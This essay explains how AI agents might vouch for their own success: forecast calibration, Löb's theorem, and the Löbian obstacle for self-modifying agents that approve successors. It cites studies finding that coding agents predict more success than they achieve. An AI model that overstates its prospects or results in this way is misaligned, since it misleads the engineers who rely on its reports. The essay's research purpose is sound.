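# Can an AI Agent Know It Will Succeed? The Limits of Self-Proof and Self-Prediction

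## Three ways an agent might vouch for its own future performance

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files and running commands, and chooses its next step from the results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who wants a coding agent to repair a fault in the service that logs users in. Before handing over the repair, she asks how likely the agent is to succeed. The first estimate is 72%, on the grounds that the error message clearly indicates the problem. Partway through the work, the estimate is 78%. Once the patch (the set of edits to the code) is complete, the estimate is 92% in one review and 85% in a second review with instructions to look for problems, but the patch fails.

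That failure doesn't refute any of the four numbers, since a 72% chance of success leaves a 28% chance of failure. For a claim that a single failure could refute, the engineer needed a proof, which reasons from stated premises to the conclusion that the fault will be gone. If the premises are true and each step is valid, the patch cannot fail. Before and during the work, she got predictions, which commit the agent only to a success rate over many similar tasks. The two reviews were checks, which assess a particular patch after it is written, whereas a prediction made at the start is about whatever patch the agent will end up writing.

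Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separate "in-advance" confidence from "after-the-fact" confidence, and point out that where failure has serious consequences, an agent has to know when not to act. Only a forecast made in advance can prevent a doomed attempt. A later check can still keep a bad patch out of the product or send a doubtful one to a human reviewer, and it can draw on more information. In Kaddour and colleagues' set-up, the agent that forecasts in advance may read the code but may not run or change it, while the reviewing agent sees the patch in place.

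A check can be a proof. Once a patch exists, an engineer can sometimes prove that the code meets its specification, and this creates no paradox. The difficulties logicians found arise when a reasoner tries to prove something general about its own conclusions, including those it has not yet reached.

"Itself" needs a little care too. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity they study as the probability that an agent succeeds, given what the forecaster knows:

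P(IS) = P(agent running on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | information *I*)

"IS" stands for "I succeed", and the information *I* may include the task description, the state of the code, a half-finished attempt or a complete patch. The forecaster runs on the same model *M* as the working agent but may have different instructions and information. The "self" here is therefore the shared model, and one running copy may be judging another. Logicians treat the self similarly when they ask whether an agent can approve a successor that reasons by the same rules.

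### What a proof would have to show

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a machine must be able to decide whether any given statement is an axiom and whether any given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction.

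A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. This is a minimal requirement, but a system that fails it is useless, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent system therefore proves even its own consistency. So a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe that it is consistent.

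Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency because it requires every theorem to be true. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. Suppose the coding agent reasons from axioms about the login service, and one of them wrongly says that login tokens last an hour instead of a day. The axioms are still consistent, because they describe a possible service. The agent can validly prove from them that its patch will work, but this does not establish that the patch will work on the real service. Arithmetic provides another example. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The enlarged system proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not encode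 such a proof.

Even a sound agent, one that proves only true statements, may do a task badly. A system with no axioms beyond pure logic is sound, but it will never repair a login service. A sound agent may also run out of time before it derives a useful truth, or may prove that its patch meets a specification that omits the user's complaint. Nor is soundness necessary for doing a task well, since engineers with contradictory beliefs about their own code fix faults every day.

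To ask whether a system can establish its own soundness, we need a way to express statements about proofs within the system. Gödel did this by assigning a number to every formula and every proof, which turns "this is a proof of that" into a statement about numbers. Logicians write □P for the statement that a proof of P exists in the system or, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, that P "is provable in T", where T is the system. Let P be the statement that the patched service rejects every expired token. Then □P means only that a proof of P exists, so if the system is unsound, □P could be true while P is false.

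The formula □P → P means that if the system proves P, then P is true. It expresses trust in the system only about P. A system of this kind cannot define truth for its own language, so no single sentence in that language can express "everything provable here is true". Logicians instead write a separate □P → P for each statement P. When P is a contradiction, the formula amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, so consistency is only one instance of the much larger claim of soundness.

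Suppose the coding agent may submit a patch only after proving that it works. Before any code exists, the engineer asks whether the patch will work. With no patch to reason about, the agent can only say that it will submit only what it has proved, and that what it proves is true. The second claim is □P → P, asserted for a P that nobody has written down yet. Löb's theorem is the obstacle, because it lets a system prove □P → P only for statements P that the system already proves.

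### Scoring a forecast

A proof can be checked on its own, but forecasts can only be judged over many tasks. If an agent gives each of 100 tasks an 80% chance of success and completes only 40, its forecasts were too high.

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate, here 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 tasks with an 80% forecast succeed. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping tasks with similar forecasts, taking the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the success rate in each group, and averaging these differences weighted by group size. This agent has only one group, so its calibration error is also 0.40. The two measures differ when an agent's forecasts are too high for some groups and too low for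 others, because these errors offset each other in the overconfidence figure but not in the calibration error.

The Brier score works task by task. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better:

Brier score = (40 × 0.2² + 60 × 0.8²) / 100 = (1.6 + 38.4) / 100 = 0.40

None of this shows whether the agent can tell its good prospects from its bad ones. Researchers measure that with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs and every one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

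Someone who has seen the record can tell the agent to restate every forecast as 40%. Overconfidence and calibration error both drop to 0, and the Brier score improves to (40 × 0.6² + 60 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.24. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair is still a tie, so the forecasts still don't help identify which 60 tasks the agent will fail.

A second hypothetical agent makes the opposite mistake. It completes the same 40 tasks, but it estimates a 90% chance of success on each of those and a 70% chance on each of the 60 it fails.

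| Forecasts | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the 40 successes, 70% on the 60 failures | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

The second agent has the largest calibration error, yet it is the one to hire. If a success earns a dollar and a failure costs a dollar, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 50%. An agent that forecasts 80% for every task attempts them all and loses $20, while one that forecasts 40% for every task attempts none and earns nothing. The second agent also attempts every task under the 50% rule and loses $20, but an employer who notices the pattern can move the cut-off to 80% and earn $40, the most these tasks can yield. An outsider with a record of past results can correct bad calibration, at least while new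 tasks resemble the old ones, but that correction cannot produce a ranking that the forecasts never contained. Kaddour and colleagues make the same distinction when they ask whether a change of instructions lowers all of an agent's forecasts equally or lowers them more on the tasks it fails. Only the second kind of change helps identify those tasks.

### Where the question came from

The strict version of the question is much older than AI agents. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a variant of Gödel's construction, a sentence that asserts its own provability, is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, using what is now called Löb's theorem. Löb credited the general form of the theorem to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia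 of Philosophy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, applied the result to self-trust in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a blog post of 19 August 2008. The post compares two ways of strengthening Peano arithmetic. The first adds the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, which safely produces a stronger system. The second adds the assumption that whatever the new system itself proves is true, and by Löb's theorem that system proves everything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a pocket calculator. A calculator that works out 2 + 3 will display 5, but one that works out "what do I display when someone enters 2 + 3?" could display 54 and be correct. Yudkowsky advises trusting a thought because it follows from specific rules that deserve trust, and never merely because one thinks it.

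The title overstates the theorem. As a commenter on a later reposting observed, Löb's theorem does not rule out a system that proves only truths. Such a system can exist, and people outside it can have good grounds to rely on it, but it contains no proof of its own soundness. The step from formal systems to human thinking is an analogy, and Yudkowsky presents it as one. A companion post, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, makes the link to machines in a parenthesis, noting that the result may be a problem for AIs that modify themselves.

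Another post, *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, connects that problem with calibration. Its author imagines an AI that could save energy by replacing its deduction engine with a random guesser, and asks what would justify keeping the engine. A reader objected that the AI needs no proof of soundness for this, because it can deduce that random choices would turn out worse. The author replied with an example of two boxes, one holding a nickel and the other death. Preferring the engine's verdict to a guess means accepting that if the engine reports box A as better, then box A is better, which is □P → P again. The reader was not persuaded that an AI must certify its engine before using it, and the exchange ended without settling the point.

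The same post suggests a softer kind of self-trust. An AI believes in its own calibration if it thinks the chance that it will assign a statement probability *p* and the statement will be true equals *p* times the chance that it will assign that probability. When *p* is 1, the AI is certain that whatever it is certain of is true, and the author expected Löb's argument to apply again. The author left open whether a reasoner only 99% sure of its own calibration would escape the argument.

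Experimenters have instead asked language models to estimate their chance of success and compared the estimates with results. Kaddour and colleagues trace their measure to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Success on a task, unlike a single answer, depends on a long run of edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong. Löb's theorem does not determine how accurate these forecasts are, because a language model has no fixed list of axioms and a forecast of 72% is not a theorem, so their accuracy has to be measured. Barkan and colleagues, Kaddour and colleagues and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) all report agents that predicted more success than they achieved.

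## Why a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own reasoning sound

Löb's theorem implies that the coding agent can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. The proof is twelve lines long and requires only three facts about the formula □ and one self-referential sentence.

Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. "T proves A" is a claim about T, made from outside. □A is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* connects the two through three provability conditions:

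- **C1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **C2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **C3.** T proves □A → □□A.

C1 holds because a proof is finite, so a number can encode it. If A has a proof, T can prove by calculation that a particular number encodes it, and therefore that some number encodes a proof of A. C2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. Proving C3 means carrying out the argument for C1 inside T, which takes about a dozen tedious pages for Peano arithmetic. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out such conditions in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them.

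C1 applies only to statements that T has proved, so it differs from A → □A ("whatever is true is provable"), though the two are easy to confuse. The conditions also don't include the converse, □A → A.

These conditions are weak. Even a formula that means only "this is a sentence" satisfies all three, so the argument below depends on very little of what defines a proof.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

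The self-referring sentence comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula with a gap for the number of a sentence, the lemma gives a sentence that T proves equivalent to the formula with that sentence's own number in the gap. For the formula "if sentence number __ is provable, then P", the lemma gives a sentence Ψ such that T proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).

Curry's paradox uses a similar sentence: "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and since its "if" part is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. This paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable." It then needs a step from provable to true, which it assumes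 only for the statement P.

| Line | T proves | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P) | Ψ amounts to "if Ψ is provable, then P" (diagonal lemma). |
| 2 | Ψ → (□Ψ → P) | This is the left-to-right half of line 1. |
| 3 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)) | T has proved line 2, so it proves that line 2 is provable (C1). |
| 4 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | If Ψ has a proof, joining it to the proof of line 2 gives a proof of "if Ψ is provable, then P" (C2). |
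| 5 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | If "Ψ is provable" also has a proof, the two combine into a proof of P (C2). |
| 6 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | If Ψ has a proof, then "Ψ is provable" has one too (C3). |
| 7 | □Ψ → □P | Line 6 supplies what line 5 still needed, so a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of P. |
| 8 | □P → P | This is the assumption that if P is provable, P is true. |
| 9 | □Ψ → P | By lines 7 and 8, if Ψ is provable, then P. |
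| 10 | Ψ | Line 9 is what Ψ amounts to, so T has now proved Ψ. |
| 11 | □Ψ | T has proved Ψ, so it proves that Ψ is provable (C1). |
| 12 | P | This follows from lines 9 and 11. |

The first seven lines hold for every P, true or false. The assumption of trust first appears at line 8, and from there P follows in four steps without any evidence about P. Bailitis (2024) wrote out the proof in *Löb's Theorem* for Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically.

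Conversely, if T proves P, then it also proves □P → P, because a conditional with a proven conclusion is itself provable. So T proves □P → P for exactly the statements P that it can prove. If the agent cannot prove that the patch works, then it cannot prove "if I prove that the patch works, it works" either.

### No system can certify its own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let P be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "T is consistent" is then written ¬□(0 = 1), "no proof of 0 = 1 exists". Since 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proves this implication, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. So a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Gödel announced the result at the end of his 1931 paper but only outlined a proof, which used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability.

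This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves the conditional "if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent". An agent that reasons in T can therefore prove this limit on its own reasoning.

A weaker system cannot prove T consistent either, because T can prove everything that the weaker system can. This defeated Hilbert's plan to secure all of mathematics by proving it consistent in a modest theory about finite strings of symbols. A stronger system can prove T consistent, but someone who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt a stronger system that contains it.

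Suppose an engineer is choosing between two proof-based agents and asks each to prove its own consistency. A consistent agent can never do this, but an inconsistent one always can, because its system proves every statement. So any agent that produces the proof is inconsistent. The engineer learns little if an agent produces no proof, because an inconsistent agent may not have found one yet.

### Consistent and still wrong

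Even if the engineer learned from a reliable outside source that the agent's system was consistent, some of its theorems could still be false. This happens in the earlier example of Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If adding the axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove the axiom false and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it can't do that if it is consistent, so the enlarged system is consistent too. But the enlarged system proves its own inconsistency, because any proof in Peano arithmetic is also a proof in the enlarged system. It therefore proves that 0 = 1 is provable in it, and it also proves that 0 = 1 is false. Together these refute one instance of its own soundness, that if 0 = 1 is provable then it is true, without producing a contradiction in the system.

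An agent with these axioms would predict its own work badly. Suppose it runs a program that checks the proofs of Peano arithmetic one at a time and stops when it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The agent can prove that the program will stop, but if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program runs forever. Waiting never forces the agent to retract its theorem, because any finite delay is compatible with the program stopping eventually.

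However, if a consistent system that includes arithmetic proves that a fully specified program will never do something, the program never will, at least on a machine that runs it faithfully. Suppose the system proved that a program never deletes an account, but the program would in fact delete one at step 1,000. By calculating the first 1,000 steps, the system could also prove that the deletion happens, which would be a contradiction. No such argument covers a proof that a program will eventually do something, so a consistent agent could still prove that its program will finish the job and be wrong. The agent also can't use this guarantee to vouch for its own proofs, because it would first have to prove that it is consistent.

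### An agent that acts only on proof

Logicians had known about these limits for decades before anyone asked how they affect a machine that must decide whether to build another machine. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve further ones, like tiles in a repeating pattern. The limits caused a difficulty for these agents, which they called the Löbian obstacle.

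Benja Fallenstein, who researched the problem with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained it in an interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome will be good, and it considers rewriting itself into a version with the same rule and the same idea of a good outcome. To approve the rewrite, the AI must infer that the new version's actions will have good outcomes from the fact that it will act only on proofs that they will. That inference is □P → P again, which Löb's theorem prevents the AI from making.

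To see exactly where the inference comes in, we need a more detailed design. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), describe an agent with three parts:

- A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing.
- A suggester, which may be very clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes another action along with a formal proof in T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. (Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)
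- A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default.

Write u(o, a) for the expected utility of action a after observation o, and d(o) for the default action. The suggester must then prove

u(o, a) ≥ u(o, d(o)).

The verifier accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default, so the verifier doesn't have to check whether the suggester is wise or honest. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can therefore conclude that the agent will do at least as well as the default.

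Suppose the action under consideration installs a successor of the same design, with its own utility function u′ and default actions d′. After its next observation o′, the successor will take some action s(o′). The agent can approve the installation if it proves three things:

1. The value of installing the successor is the average of u′(o′, s(o′)) over the possible observations, plus a term for the chance that the successor does not get to observe and act as designed.
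2. If the successor only ever took its defaults, installing it would still be worth at least as much as the agent's own default.
3. For every observation, u′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ u′(o′, d′(o′)), so the successor's actual choice is at least as good as its default.

Facts about the world settle items 1 and 2. For item 3, the agent reads the successor's code and finds that, for each observation, the successor either takes its default action, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal, or has found a proof that its action is at least as good as the default. In the second case, the agent has □(u′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ u′(o′, d′(o′))), where □ means "provable in the successor's system", but it needs the inequality without the box. Removing the box requires soundness, and if the successor reasons in the same system as the agent, Löb's theorem blocks this step.

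Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.5, and the successor will receive one of two bug reports with equal probability. Its default is worth 0.7 on the first report and 0.3 on the second, which also averages 0.5. On the first report, the successor would in fact find a repair worth 0.9 and prove that it beats the default, so installing the successor is worth (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. The agent can prove that the successor will depart from a default only after proving that the alternative is better. But the agent can't prove from this alone that the repair is worth at least 0.7, so it can't rule out that the repair is worth 0 and installing the successor is worth only (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15.

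With only two reports, the agent can also avoid the problem by running the successor's code on both and checking the proofs the successor finds. But this requires doing the successor's work in advance, which is unworkable when the successor is more capable or will face situations that nobody can list.

We could instead give T an axiom that lets the agent remove the box. The diagonal lemma lets us write such a system, but by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement the axiom covers. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, it would prove that every action available to the successor is at least as good as the default, so the verifier would approve any of them. They also show that the same axiom can lead an agent to put off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox.

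If we leave the axiom out and use only the standard axioms of set theory, the argument for approval fails. The agent then can't justify an obviously safe rewrite, or even leaving its code alone, because in this model staying the same means having an identical successor.

The problem also affects an earlier proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. On Fallenstein and Soares's analysis, a Gödel machine cannot approve a successor that checks proofs in the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any change is strictly better than no change, because it cannot prove that its present theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could approve any policy, and might by luck choose the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a sensible improvement beats staying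 as it is.

### When a proof exists but the machine may not act

The problem arises even when an agent doesn't hand control to a successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that reasons in a system S and is permitted to perform some action once it has established a statement A. He gives four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which the machine seems to have every reason to act but still isn't permitted to.

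In the simplest case, a machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Even if the machine is certain that the assistant works correctly, it may infer only □A, that A is provable in S. To infer A itself, it has to retrieve the proof and check every line. In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Muehlhauser asked for a plain explanation, and Weaver described someone who must be sure that a spaceship won't blow up before building it. A program fills in the tedious details of a safety proof and reports that the proof is correct. The builder has proved that the program works, so a second check is certain to give the same result, but the builder still has to do it.

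The machine can get stuck in this way without an assistant. It might have a short proof that a certain procedure would generate a proof of A, but the generated proof would be too long for the machine ever to carry out. It would then have established that A is provable without being able to prove A in practice.

Weaver notes that allowing the machine to act on □A as well as on A solves both cases. The machine then no longer needs to deduce A from □A. It still can't make that deduction, so the change doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

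That change fails when the condition for action is a generalisation, "A(n) holds for every n". A machine may be able to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but not the generalisation. This can be unsurprising, because each instance may take a finite calculation while no single reason covers them all. The claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s might be an example. In Weaver's case, however, the machine has also proved that every instance is provable, and it still can't infer that every instance is true.

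Weaver shows that no consistent system S of the relevant kind can always make this inference. Let A(n) be the statement "the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". The following argument can be carried out inside S for any n. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(n) is provable. If n does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). S therefore proves that A(n) is provable for all n. If S could then prove that A(n) is true for all n, it would have proved its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem.

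This case matters most for an agent asked to vouch for its future. The agent can check any piece of reasoning and confirm that it isn't a proof of a contradiction. It can even prove in advance that each of these results is provable. But it can't conclude that no contradiction will ever turn up. Letting it accept a generalisation whenever it proves that the generalisation is provable doesn't help, because it has proved only that each instance is provable.

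In Weaver's remaining case, the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable" but proves neither half. Proving either half would permit the action under the more generous rule. Weaver's example used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open. In the example, the builder has a proof that the spaceship is safe if the hypothesis is true, and that a safety proof exists if it is false. The builder still cannot proceed until someone settles the hypothesis.

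A cruder rule would let the machine delete every □ from a theorem and act on the result. But Peano arithmetic proves "if my consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable". Without the boxes, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. So the rule can lead the machine to act on a false statement obtained from a true theorem.

### Verified programs and everyday self-prediction

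Software engineers routinely prove things about programs, even though Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They stick to programs that are easy to analyse, or use tests that sometimes return "don't know" but never approve a faulty program. People also make plans that depend on predicting their own behaviour, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from doing so. This raises the question of why an AI should be any worse off.

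Löb's theorem rules out a general proof that everything an agent will ever conclude is true, but the agent can still prove particular facts about its own code. It may prove that one of its routines always finishes within a million steps, or that its patch never accepts an expired login token. It may even prove that its verifier accepts only valid proofs in T. But it can't prove in general that a valid proof in T has a true conclusion. Most software verification doesn't need that claim, because most software doesn't decide what to do by searching for proofs in the same system that engineers use to verify it.

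The people who worked on the obstacle accepted this. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser to expect a future AI to prove theorems about all of its own parts, such as a limit on the running time of its image-processing code. These theorems would describe an ideal computer. A cosmic ray can always flip a transistor in a real one, so the AI would need probabilities and error correction to get from the theorem to a claim about the physical machine.

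The main disagreement is over whether an agent needs the blanket guarantee. Fallenstein's argument that it does assumes an AI that rewrites itself billions of times and must keep its goals throughout. A risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of getting through a billion rewrites. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory that can bound the risk of failure over long periods. Fallenstein replied that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but that most steps would still need extreme confidence. Tests couldn't provide that confidence, because an early version of the AI can't simulate what a far more powerful descendant will do. Fallenstein knew of no other source for it except formally verified proof. But an early version can't examine the detailed design of a distant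 descendant either, so it would have to rely on a general argument that the descendant acts only on proofs, and that argument would again require □P → P.

That is a good argument about an AI of that kind, but it is much weaker for the agent repairing a login service. The engineer doesn't need one-in-100-billion odds, and the agent can prove facts about a particular patch without first proving that all its reasoning is sound. Fallenstein called the agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model" and didn't expect any realistic AI to prove that its actions would turn out well.

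People get by without this guarantee because they predict their own behaviour from past experience rather than by proof, accept that they will sometimes be wrong, and adjust. Fallenstein replied that human experience involves only small changes. A person who switches political sides keeps the same brain design, whereas a self-improving AI might replace its own. Fallenstein thought that a human who made a long series of such deep changes would probably fail to preserve their values, or would need computer-checked proofs too. No one has tested this last claim, so it is conjecture.

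A mathematician may also seem to do what T can't, by looking at a set of axioms and seeing that they are correct. Gödel discussed this in a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Someone who sees with certainty that certain axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical fact that the axioms don't prove. So nobody can coherently claim to see that the axioms are correct and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. A person who vouches for a fixed set of axioms is therefore reasoning from more than those axioms, while the agent in Löb's theorem has nothing else to reason from.

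According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that estimate probabilities instead of demanding proofs, though he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, probabilities don't remove every problem of self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system, which Paul Christiano and colleagues built on probabilities to get around the obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based agents.

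## Proofs about one's own choices that lead to failure

An agent that wants a button pressed, but doesn't care when, can reason itself into never pressing it. Fallenstein and Soares use this example to explain the procrastination paradox. At each moment the agent can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code and situation unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Waiting seems harmless, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

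The Löbian obstacle stops an agent from carrying out good plans. In the cases in this section, the agent instead completes an argument about itself, acts on it and fails. This happens in the five-and-ten problem and in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. Depending on the case, the argument may have an invalid step or a false assumption, or the agent may have a correct proof but a bad rule for acting on it.

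### Leaving the button to a later self

In the formal version, the agent has the suggester and verifier described earlier. Its default action is to press the button, which is worth 1. The suggester proposes waiting, so it must prove the statement W, that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing. Because waiting changes nothing, it is worth exactly as much as whatever the agent does next. The proof of W has four lines:

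1. At the next moment, the agent will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, waiting now is worth 1, so W is true.
3. If it waits, its verifier must have accepted a proof of W, so □W.
4. Whatever the agent's system proves is true, so □W → W, and W is true in this case too.

The verifier accepts the proof at every moment, nobody presses the button, and waiting turns out to be worth 0.

The first three lines follow from the set-up and the agent's code. The fourth is the self-trust axiom. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory lacks that axiom, so its proof stops at □W. The suggester then has no valid proof to offer, and the agent presses the button by default. Even a cleverer suggester couldn't offer a valid proof of W, because the agent would then wait forever and W would be false, which can't happen if the system proves only truths. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle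 is how set theory solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way of removing the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

The logic is valid, but the assumption □W → W is false, because the agent has a proof of W and W is untrue.

The informal argument needs only enough trust in one's later self and doesn't depend on the details of formal proof, so the example matters even though a system with this axiom is inconsistent and proves everything. Researchers have used versions of the argument against two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, including the system by Christiano and colleagues.

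The agent trusts its later self to press the button, but the chain of deferrals has no last member. Suppose the button stops working after the third moment. An agent that has waited until the third moment must press, so an agent at the second moment can run its own code forward, see that it will press, and safely wait. Each deferral then depends on a real press later. Without a deadline, each deferral depends only on the next one. If the agent always waits, the rule for valuing a wait only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, so 0 and 1 both satisfy it.

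A penalty for delay would also expose the mistake. If pressing the button lost a tenth of its value at each moment, waiting could be worth at most 0.9, while pressing now would be worth 1. Most real tasks have a deadline or a penalty for delay, so an agent in real use is unlikely to fail in quite this way. The example is more troubling for a theory of good reasoning, because anyone can see that the agent has to press the button at some point, yet the formal argument doesn't lead to that conclusion.

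### A correct proof that recommends the slow road

In the five-and-ten problem, which arises without a trust axiom, an agent that cares only about money must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why this can be hard for a machine that knows its own code. To compare the notes, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But if it can predict which one it will take, it has to reason about taking the other while knowing that it won't.

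In classical logic, "if A, then B" (a material implication) is true whenever A is false. An agent that has proved it won't take the ten can therefore prove both "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million". Reasoning with probabilities has a similar problem, because calculating the expected outcome of an action with probability 0 means dividing by zero.

A parable about a self-driving car shows how this leads to a bad choice. The car can take a fast route, which arrives at 1pm, or a slow one, which arrives at 2pm, and its goal is to arrive as early as possible. It has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program. The program lists all nine sentences of the form "if I take FAST, I arrive at X, and if I take SLOW, I arrive at Y", where X and Y can each be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. It shuffles the list, then searches for a proof of each sentence in turn, up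 to a million characters long. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier time in that sentence.

By chance, the first sentence is "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take SLOW, I arrive at 2pm". Call it S. The car reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Then my search will find it, and I'll take SLOW, because 2pm is the earlier time in S.
3. According to the map, I'll arrive at 2pm. So "if I take SLOW, I arrive at 2pm" is true.
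4. I won't have taken FAST. So "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm" is true, by material implication.
5. Both halves of S are then true, which gives □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The search duly finds a proof of S, and the car takes the slow route.

The argument is valid, and S is true once the car has taken SLOW, because its first half would be false only if the car took FAST and arrived at a time other than 3pm. The car also predicted its own behaviour correctly, including its arrival time. The fault is in the decision rule, which compares the two times in S as if both described the roads. Only the 2pm does, since the 3pm is in S only because the car doesn't take FAST.

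Most wrong sentences can't mislead the car like this, because the sentence has to give the correct arrival time for the route it leads the car to take. If S had given 1pm for the slow route, the car would have taken that route and arrived at 2pm, and the argument would have failed at line 3.

The argument also seems to conflict with the rule that a system can't prove that everything it proves is true, and a reader of the parable objected that the car's reasoning was unsound. The parable's author replied that the car never makes the general assumption that provable statements are true. It derives □S → S for this one sentence, because a proof of S would cause the car to do what makes S true. In the procrastination paradox, by contrast, the step from provable to true was an axiom.

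The same reader found a mistake in the first version of the story. Step 5a of the program originally had the car search for a proof that a sentence was *consistent with* its model of the world. But a statement and its negation can each be consistent with the same axioms, so a car that accepted every such sentence would accept contradictory ones. Worse, such a proof would also show that the axioms themselves are consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem every search would fail unless the car's system was inconsistent. The author accepted the correction and changed the step to the version above, which searches for a proof of the sentence itself.

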